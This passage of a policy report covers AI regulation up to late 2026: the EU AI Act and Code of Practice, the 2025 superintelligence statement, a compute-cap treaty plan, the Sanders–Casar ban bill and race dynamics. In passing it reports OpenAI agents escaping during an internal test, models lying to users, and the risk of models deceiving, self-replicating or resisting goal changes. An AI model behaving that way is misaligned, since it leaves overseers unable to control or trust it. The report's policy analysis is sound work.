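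A technical dispute also arose over how to choose the models for the stricter tier. Google (2023) considered computation a poor measure of risk and preferred to assess what models can do. Stanford CRFM suggested measuring a model's impact on society, for instance by counting its users or the applications that depend on it. This would suit risks such as bias, which grow with the number of people affected, but would poorly suit loss of control, which could happen before a model has any users. Bengio told Marcus that the proposed criterion was imperfect and would need refining, but that any criterion was far better than leaving foundation models out.

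### What the Act requires

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The final Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models don't need to supply most of the documentation, which partly met LAION's concern.

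Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, even if the models are open-source. They must test the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's preamble lists problems with controlling models and models that copy themselves among the risks to consider.

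The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. It can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof on this one question. The Commission can also designate smaller models, using criteria such as their abilities and number of users, and can change the threshold. This flexibility addresses much of Google's and Stanford's criticism.

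The EU's threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's, and it has no cost test. If $10^{18}$ operations cost $1, training a model that reaches the threshold costs about $10 million. That figure falls as computing gets cheaper, so the stricter tier could eventually cover many more than the 20 companies the scientists mentioned unless the Commission raises the threshold.

The maximum fine is

$$\max(\text{€}15\text{ million},\ 0.03 \times \text{worldwide annual turnover})$$

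The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

| What the scientists wanted in November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Legal duties for developers of foundation models, not only for those who use them | Yes |
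| Stricter duties for the few most powerful models | Yes, above $10^{25}$ operations or by designation |
| Documentation for businesses that build on a model | Yes, with an exemption for most open-source models |
| Independent tests before release and regularly afterwards | No, but the Commission can carry out its own evaluations |
| Enforceable rules instead of a voluntary code | Yes, with a voluntary code as one way to comply |

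The lack of independent tests is a serious loss. *Attachez vos ceintures*, a newsletter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, points out that nobody can sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without third-party certification, while AI developers assess themselves against limits they chose. The Act also falls well short of what Bengio asked of the US Senate that same December, because it doesn't require companies to get permission to train or release a model.

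### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but doesn't specify how. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the Commission therefore had experts draft a Code of Practice, which companies could follow until standards bodies wrote detailed technical standards. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the law, which is the main difference from what France, Germany and Italy had proposed.

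Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code. Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures against systemic risk, and Schaake chaired the one on how companies govern risk internally. Both had warned against a voluntary code in 2023, but the voluntary code they helped write was backed by a law. The work began in autumn 2024, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, according to *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025).

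The Code requires signatories to consider four risks for every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and AI that improves other AI. Bengio and Russell had been warning about much the same things.

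Under the Code, a company decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk. It then tests the model, and may continue developing or releasing it only if the results are within those limits. By the time of release, it sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Outside evaluators should normally take part, which restores some of the independent testing that the Act left out. But a company can skip them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified. And because the company sets its own limits, a reckless one could comply by accepting a lot of risk.

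Some lawmakers who helped write the Act thought the Code neglected other dangers. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025, current and former EU lawmakers complained that the Code's third draft made tests for large-scale discrimination and disinformation "entirely voluntary" although the Act required them. The final list of four risks still doesn't include discrimination, and it reflects the priorities of Bengio's side of the field more than those of researchers who study bias.

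OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose lobbying had nearly kept such duties out of the law. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

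In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission was unwilling to offer a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. But in November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a simplification package that would postpone the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

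DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* now calls August 2026 the "original" date for most of the Act. Sorainen (2026) lists the provisions that became enforceable that month as those on general-purpose models, prohibited practices and transparency. The Commission can therefore already fine the developers of general-purpose models, whom the 2021 draft barely covered. The rules on high-risk uses, which were the core of that draft, take effect later.

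Bengio and Russell concentrated on enforcement. On 9 July 2026 they joined CeSIA, six other European organisations and Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, in an open letter to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. They asked her to make full use of the new powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. This request to apply an existing law was much smaller than the ones they made elsewhere in 2026.

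The Commission has few people to enforce the Act. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom it appointed by June 2026 for two-year terms (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026). The panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the staff would have to do most of the investigating. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

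The attack on Hugging Face became the Act's first test. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that the EU considered the Act strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or even bans. By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

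A fine would be harder to justify. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. If OpenAI had not yet released the models involved, it could argue that the Act didn't apply. The Commission could reply that the duty to reduce systemic risks would achieve little if it began only at release, and that OpenAI had signed a Code that covers development too. Fines can cover only conduct since the duties took effect, and much of a provider's legal exposure would depend on when each model reached the market.

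### How much credit the scientists deserve

The November letters probably mattered less than their timing suggests. The Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models five months earlier, and the Council had begun to cover general-purpose systems the year before. Other researchers had campaigned for this separately. A group including Timnit Gebru, known for her work on the harms of current AI, and the AI Now Institute published a policy brief against exempting developers, with support from 57 institutions and individuals, according to the Mozilla Foundation. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and others also wrote to the French, German and Italian leaders in the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), which does not list Bengio or Russell as signatories.

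The negotiators had their own reasons to settle. European elections were due in June 2024, so a failure in December could have delayed the law for a long time. Fortune (2023) reported that the Commission had already drafted a compromise that would have required documentation and monitoring for particularly powerful models, and Agence Europe reported that the Parliament's negotiators were open to a code of conduct. The final deal combined these ideas and would have been plausible without any letter from scientists. Still, France, Germany and Italy had a lot of influence, and public opposition from three of the field's most famous researchers must have made their position less comfortable.

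The scientists probably had more influence earlier in 2023. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which criticizes the Act, blames ChatGPT and "apocalyptic scenarios" for the rushed section on general-purpose models, and mentions the pause letter, which Bengio and Russell had signed. In September 2023 von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement, which all three had signed, in her annual address to the Parliament. ChatGPT would have forced legislators to address general-purpose models anyway, but it doesn't explain why they created a separate tier for systemic risk and included problems of control among the dangers.

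Bengio's influence is easiest to see in the Code. He led the group that wrote its technical safety measures, and loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. But he was one of 13 chairs and vice-chairs, who had to consider comments from hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners. The Code lets companies set their own limits on risk, which he had argued against in Washington.

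## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid?

The EU's rules, like California's and New York's, govern how companies build powerful AI without limiting how powerful it may become. On 22 October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a statement in favor of such a limit. Apart from a short preamble, the statement consists only of a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control.

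The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, organised the statement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 2,000 people had signed when The Daily Beast reported on it that day. The total passed 15,000 by the evening and reached almost 65,000 by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. It has since passed 71,000. Because anyone could sign, these totals show how far the statement spread but are weak evidence of expert opinion.

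The scientists who signed include Andrew Yao, a co-author of the Science paper on extreme risks, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They joined an odd political coalition that included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The institute's lists of notable signatories don't include LeCun, Ng, Li, Altman, Hassabis or Amodei. The last three had all signed the extinction statement in 2023, but it was easier for chief executives to agree that extinction was a serious risk than to agree to stop working towards the technology that might cause it.

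The new statement is narrower than the pause letter but stricter. It would prohibit only superintelligence, whereas the letter asked labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The letter's pause was to last at least six months, but the statement sets no period. The prohibition would continue while the evidence about safety is inconclusive, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to build it. Like the letter, the statement names no country, regulator or penalty.

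### Why the scientists signed

Bengio gave his reasons in the institute's announcement. He thought frontier systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He wanted researchers to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or misuse, before anyone moved on to superintelligence. He also wanted the public to have a much stronger say. So he doesn't rule out superintelligence forever, but few useful technologies would pass his safety test if a regulator read it literally.

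Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers say could well cause human extinction. He has a point, since drug law stops companies from selling untested medicines and nobody calls that a ban on medicine. But drug companies know which trials to run, and several dozen new drugs pass every year. Nobody yet knows how to meet the statement's first condition, and until someone does, the prohibition would work as a ban. Russell's description also leaves out the second condition, which is a democratic check rather than a safety measure. Even a company that had proved its system safe would still have to wait for the public to agree.

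The announcement doesn't quote Hinton. His reasons are probably close to what he told CNN a year later, that a kill switch won't work in the long run. If people can't switch off a system much smarter than they are, they have to stop anyone from building it.

### What the public thinks

The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, a figure that includes people who would never allow it. 73% supported robust regulation of AI, and only 5% backed the status quo of unregulated development.

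With 2,000 respondents, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The wording is a bigger concern, because it is hard to object to waiting until something is "safe and controllable", and most respondents had probably never thought much about superintelligence. The institute had also taken a side in the debate. Its president, Max Tegmark, said 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone who didn't choose the status quo, including people who may have wanted only slightly more regulation.

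Tegmark added that experts want to ban superintelligence. Many do, but most of the volunteers who answered a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) earlier that year opposed halting work on artificial general intelligence. Halting that work is a different question from banning superintelligence, but the result is not evidence that most of the field wants to stop.

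The poll is more useful for judging the statement's second condition, public buy-in. If most of the 64% would accept superintelligence once scientists agreed that it was safe, meeting the first condition might secure that buy-in with little further effort, though people who would never allow it would remain opposed. The statement doesn't specify how large a majority counts as "strong", or in which countries it is needed. A poll of Americans can't show whether people in India or China accept a technology that would affect them just as much.

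### Defining something nobody has built

The Future of Life Institute has published two definitions of superintelligence, a term that Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* calls nebulous. The preamble of the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's announcement requires the system to outperform all humans at only "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beats every mathematician, programmer and lawyer but is poor at interpreting what it sees could therefore be illegal under the second definition but not the first.

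Even if a ban defined superintelligence precisely, an inspector could check whether a system outperforms all humans only by testing it, after someone had built it. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes a similar objection to proposals that define the forbidden system as whatever could lead to human extinction, because a court can't establish that until it is too late to matter. The lawyer wants the law to ban specific, measurable steps toward such a system and to hold developers strictly liable for taking them. Nuclear treaties ban such steps toward a bomb, and an inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium before it has built one.

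This mostly answers the objection about vagueness. A statute could state its purpose in terms of superintelligence and enforce it through limits on things people can measure today. But those limits would also forbid a lot of AI that isn't superintelligent.

### Limits on computation and research

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, published by the AAAI in 2026) describes how the 2025 statement could be put into practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would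 need neither.

These limits are very low. The upper one is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, so the plan would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues argue for low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limits too high could be disastrous.

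To stop secret training, the plan would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip manages about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, the time they would need to reach the upper limit is

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

or about two years. The two rules therefore fit together fairly well. The same chips could pass the lower limit in about a week, however, so for smaller runs the coalition would depend more on people asking for approval as they should.

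A limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After $t$ years, a training run at the limit would therefore be worth

$$10^{24} \times 3^{t}$$

of today's operations. In a little over four years, that comes to $10^{26}$, the threshold in SB 1047. A single discovery can also speed things up. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation by itself.

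For this reason the plan restricts research as well as training. It would prohibit work on more capable general-purpose AI and allow work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only known methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, few enough that monitoring them is conceivable. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. In the United States, courts would have to decide whether a law that stops scientists from publishing algorithms violates the right to free speech.

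A ban could also draw the line at automated AI research. The plan is meant to stop progress before any system can take over the work of AI researchers, because AI abilities could then improve faster than governments could respond. Bengio and Lessig's proposal to certify self-improving AI addresses the same danger without restricting ordinary training runs. It would mean giving up much less than a cap at $10^{24}$ operations would, but a regulator would need people inside the companies to know when someone had crossed the line.

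A legislature could also set a higher limit now and lower it if systems began to look dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a government has to control every computer that could run it, which is much more intrusive than controlling the few data centres that could train it. This is a strong argument for acting early, but it doesn't show that $10^{24}$ is the right limit, and developers have already trained many models above it without a catastrophe. The plan also works only if training continues to need a lot of computation. Scher and colleagues concede that there are early signs this may be changing, because some models now do better by using more computation when they answer.

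### Who would lift the ban?

The statement requires a consensus but doesn't specify who should determine whether one exists. A government could ask an international panel like the one behind Bengio's safety report, survey researchers, or appoint a board. Each option has a weakness. Surveys in this field get few replies. A president could appoint a board whose members share his or her view of superintelligence. Many of the people who understand frontier models best own shares in the companies that build them.

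The statement requires agreement that superintelligence "will be done safely", so the panel would also have to predict how the people building it will behave, as well as whether their method is safe. A safe method isn't enough if a careless company can ignore it. Scher and colleagues seem to have recognized this, since their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a single AI project under global monitoring. The others are a field of alignment research with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Under this plan, the ban might end for one approved project and continue for everyone else, which would make it similar to the licensing that Bengio and Russell proposed in 2023.

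The scientists might never agree. LeCun and Bengio have looked at much the same evidence for years and still disagree about whether the danger is real. If lifting the ban required near-unanimity, a small group could keep it in force forever, and some of them might have careers that depended on the ban.

One reply is that "broad" doesn't mean unanimous, and scientists have lifted a moratorium before. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, researchers at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safeguards under which most of the work could resume. But the biologists could start with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories and learn as they went, and hundreds of billions of dollars didn't depend on their decision. Gene editing of human embryos is a less encouraging case. In 2019, after a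 Chinese researcher had used it to create babies, scientists called for a moratorium on the practice, and there is still no consensus that anyone should do it.

Another reply is that continued disagreement would be a reason to wait. This is convincing if the sceptics have specific doubts that experiments could settle, but much less so if they would reject any evidence. A law could deal with that by making the panel publish the tests a developer has to pass and revisit its decision every two years, though the tests would still need to be good.

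### Testing safety without building

Critics can also object that the first condition is circular, because researchers can't test a superintelligence that nobody has built. A cap on training would make this worse, since safety researchers would have no stronger models to study.

The best reply is that engineers often establish safety without trying out the worst case. They can assess a reactor's containment without melting down a full-size reactor, by relying on physics, tests of components and experience with smaller designs. But AI has no equivalent of the physics. Bengio hopes researchers can supply one by designing systems whose structure makes them safe, which is roughly what LawZero is working on. If this succeeds, a consensus could rest partly on theory. Otherwise, the first condition might be impossible to meet, which would make the prohibition permanent in practice.

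Some people at the AI companies hope to speed this up by having AI do the alignment research, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous if they were misaligned. People would also have to trust research from systems whose own alignment was in doubt. That problem is serious, though less so for results people can check. A researcher can verify a mathematical proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but it is much harder to verify a judgement that some training method will still work on a far more capable system.

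### What people would give up

Superintelligence might cure diseases or make clean energy cheap, and a ban would delay those benefits, possibly by decades. The signatories reply that narrower tools can provide most of what people want. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that many people want powerful AI for science and medicine but don't want companies racing to replace them.

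This reply works better as a defense of the statement than of the laws that would enforce it. In principle, the statement would rule out only what superintelligence could do and other AI could not. A cap at $10^{24}$ operations would also rule out every improvement between that level and superintelligence, including ones that pose little danger. Scher and colleagues accept this and list other drawbacks. The agreement they propose would end America's lead in AI, hurt financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to foreign inspectors. They also think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but might not be long enough.

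Scher and colleagues take seriously the danger that governments would abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. They argue that superintelligence without an agreement would be worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That assumes those people could control it, which Scher and colleagues doubt. Someone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon would weigh the two dangers differently, since the surveillance would begin at once and the danger it prevents might be far away.

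### The Sanders and Casar bill

Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September.

Sanders and Casar presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, points out that Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment. But the bill goes well beyond those promises, which applied only if a company judged its own technology too dangerous. Its pause would start immediately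 and cover every developer of advanced AI.

| | 2025 statement | Scher and colleagues' agreement | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Developing superintelligence | Training above $10^{24}$ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Building or deploying superintelligence; work on other advanced AI during a pause |
| How long | Until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades | The ban is permanent; the pause lasts until a new department has rules in place |
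| Who can end it | Not stated | A council that starts with the United States and China | Congress for the ban, the department for the pause |
| Penalties | None | Sanctions and other pressure on countries | Up to 20 years in prison; companies lose the right to do business |

The definition of superintelligence changed during September. Sanders and Casar's first summary of their bill included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the summary's definition would have covered a product already on sale.

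The text is somewhat narrower. It defines a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both parts of this definition have problems that would matter a great deal in a criminal trial. The first doesn't specify whether the system has to beat an average person or the best expert, which could decide whether today's models qualify. The second has the problem the lawyer described, since nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity.

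Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Targeting precursors is the right general approach, since people can test for them before a system becomes superintelligent. But the list is far too broad for a ban, because current models already lie to users despite their developers' best efforts, as Scher and colleagues note. Stan reports that the bill's official summary treats self-modification as a warning sign, which would be much more workable than banning it.

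The pause would apply to systems trained with $10^{25}$ operations or more, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. It would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. These requirements come close to the two checks Bengio asked for in December 2023, though submitting a plan is a weaker requirement than proving that a system will be safe.

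Tying the end of the pause to the department's staffing could create strange incentives. A president who opposed AI regulation could end the pause only by staffing the regulator. A Congress that wanted the pause to continue could refuse to fund the department, and a president who wanted it to end quickly could fill the department with people who would write weak rules. A court-enforceable deadline for issuing the rules would remove some of these incentives.

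Common Dreams reports that a company that illegally developed superintelligence would lose the right to do business, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the maximum prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence, but this could work only if people still controlled the system. The ban would have to prevent anyone from building the systems that worry Hinton most, which people could not control.

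The supporters Cappelletti named when the text came out were employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were not among them, and their remarks from 2025 are only a partial guide to what they might think of the bill. Bengio spoke of advancing safely towards superintelligence, which a permanent ban rules out, and the bill is the kind of ban that Russell said he wasn't proposing. In practice, the bill and the statement may differ little for now, because Congress can repeal a permanent ban and nobody is close to meeting the statement's conditions. But a developer would have less reason to invest in proving superintelligence safe if the law offered no way to use the proof.

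Even some campaigners for AI safety did not fully support the proposal. The head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Common Dreams reported that on the day of the announcement, two other members of Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill that would only have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for AI agents.

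Cappelletti thought the ban was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill wasn't one of the three major frontier AI proposals that Hashim and colleagues described in December, but like them, it will lapse in January unless it passes first. Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek one, and Sanders cited Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union as a precedent. But the day before the bill's text came out, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

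## Can rules hold when companies and countries compete?

Trump's remark to the UN points to one of the most common objections in American politics to binding AI rules, which is that a law binds only the developers a country can reach. If the United States slows its companies down and China doesn't, Chinese companies will eventually take the lead. Someone will still build the dangerous systems, perhaps a few months later and under rules Americans have no say in, which would leave the United States weaker and the world no safer.

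Politicians in both parties argue this way. A Democratic congressman, Liccardo (2026), warned in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* that slowing innovation would let China write "the rules for the next century". The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, made the argument in September 2026, when the four biggest AI labs had just endorsed slowing down and colleagues were urging him to cancel a recess and pass a law. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN on 13 September (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He accepted that some guardrails were necessary, but he wanted the companies to take the lead and said they could halt their work at any time (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). On 29 September company leaders signed a White House accord of voluntary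 commitments on internal controls and outside review (Speaker of the House Mike Johnson, 2026, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*).

Johnson said he was fine with the labs slowing themselves down, but if a compulsory halt would let China overtake, a voluntary one would too. He was also arguing against a moratorium, and most of the scientists' requests would delay developers much less. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead. A rule that slowed their progress by a fifth would take 2.4 months off that lead every year and eliminate it in a little over three years. A two-month test before each public release would make customers wait two months, but the developer could work on its next model in the meantime. Reporting incidents takes hardly any time, and a duty to protect models against theft would help to preserve the lead. Johnson's objection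 is strongest against a long pause, or against Bengio's request for approval before full training if regulators often refuse it.

### When restraint is rational

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their developers or race. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's, in arbitrary units.

| Choices | Only the rivalry matters | Racing also risks losing control |
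|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A restrains, B races | 1, 4 | −1, 2 |
| A races, B restrains | 4, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

If only the rivalry matters, A gains a point by racing, whatever B does, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they could have had 3 each if neither had raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Johnson's argument assumes something like it.

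The last column subtracts 2 points from both countries whenever either of them races. This is the expected harm from losing control, which falls on both because a system nobody can stop would be dangerous to everyone, whoever built it. If B restrains its developers, A now does better by doing the same. If B races, A still does better by racing. So A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If $h$ is the expected harm and $q$ is the probability that B restrains its developers, A should restrain its own when

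$$q > \frac{1}{h}$$

With a harm of 2, A has to be more than 50% confident in B to choose not to race. With a harm of 10, the threshold drops to 10%, and with a harm below 1, A should race even if it trusts B completely.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call a situation like the one in the last column a trust dilemma, and conclude that imperfect inspections could support an agreement. They also argue that people who want to race should accept that they are in this situation. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence could defeat any army, but something that powerful would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. This is a good reply to people who want to race to superintelligence, but it is less effective against politicians who only want a lead in ordinary AI, or who doubt that anyone will lose control. Johnson, for example, said Americans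 shouldn't panic about the doomsday warnings.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse a more detailed version, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If two evenly matched countries are in a winner-takes-all contest and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas imply that each should pause alongside the other if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. Pausing while the other races would be justified only if losing control were almost nine times as bad. A country that is well ahead can hold back more easily, while the one behind may see the leader's caution as its only chance to catch up. So if the United States leads, China may be harder to persuade. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban, but they concede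 that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

Companies are in a similar position, except that a government can fine them. If the fine for racing is more than one point, restraint becomes the better choice even when only the rivalry matters. Competition between domestic companies is therefore an argument for binding rules. Nobody can fine the United States or China in this way, so competition between countries remains a problem for such rules.

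### The scientists' replies

In their Economist article, Bengio and Lessig replied that China already controls its AI developers and has less computing capacity. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering most chatbots to the public. American federal law has no requirement this strict. But the Chinese rules are mostly about political content, and they exempt research that doesn't reach the public. So although they show that Beijing can restrain its companies, they aren't evidence that it is doing so to prevent a loss of control over AI.

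Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, an unlikely ally, supported the claim about computing when he said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending his government's export controls, so he had a reason to say they were working. A shortage of chips also hasn't stopped Chinese companies from building good models. Swanson (2026), in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, thought two powerful open models released by Chinese developers that summer should jolt America out of its "fashionable AI fears". China's smaller computing capacity probably gives the United States some, but not unlimited, room for caution.

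Hinton relies more on shared interests. He has argued that no government wants AI to take over, so rivals can cooperate on preventing that even while they compete on everything else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on avoiding nuclear war. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, does not want to share power with AI. But this shared interest helps only if each government believes the danger is real and believes that the other does too.

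In 2023 Bengio proposed minimum international standards, backed by trade barriers against countries that stay out of an agreement. Trade barriers would work on a company that wants foreign customers, but less well on a military laboratory or an open-weight model that anyone can download. China can also retaliate. It restricted exports of rare earths when the United States raised tariffs in 2025, as Wu (2026) noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The country that stays out might also be the United States. At a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

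*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. That may be true of governments, but Roussel and colleagues mention a critic's counterexample, a plan by the head of Alibaba to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Xi also has an ordinary strategic reason to favour rules that would slow the country in the lead.

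### A treaty, a dialogue and a call for red lines

Bengio's model for a UN agency on AI is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks what countries declare about their nuclear material. Its inspectors take measurements and install cameras and seals, and its board can refer violations to the UN Security Council. An AI agency could keep an inventory of advanced chips and inspect the largest data centres.

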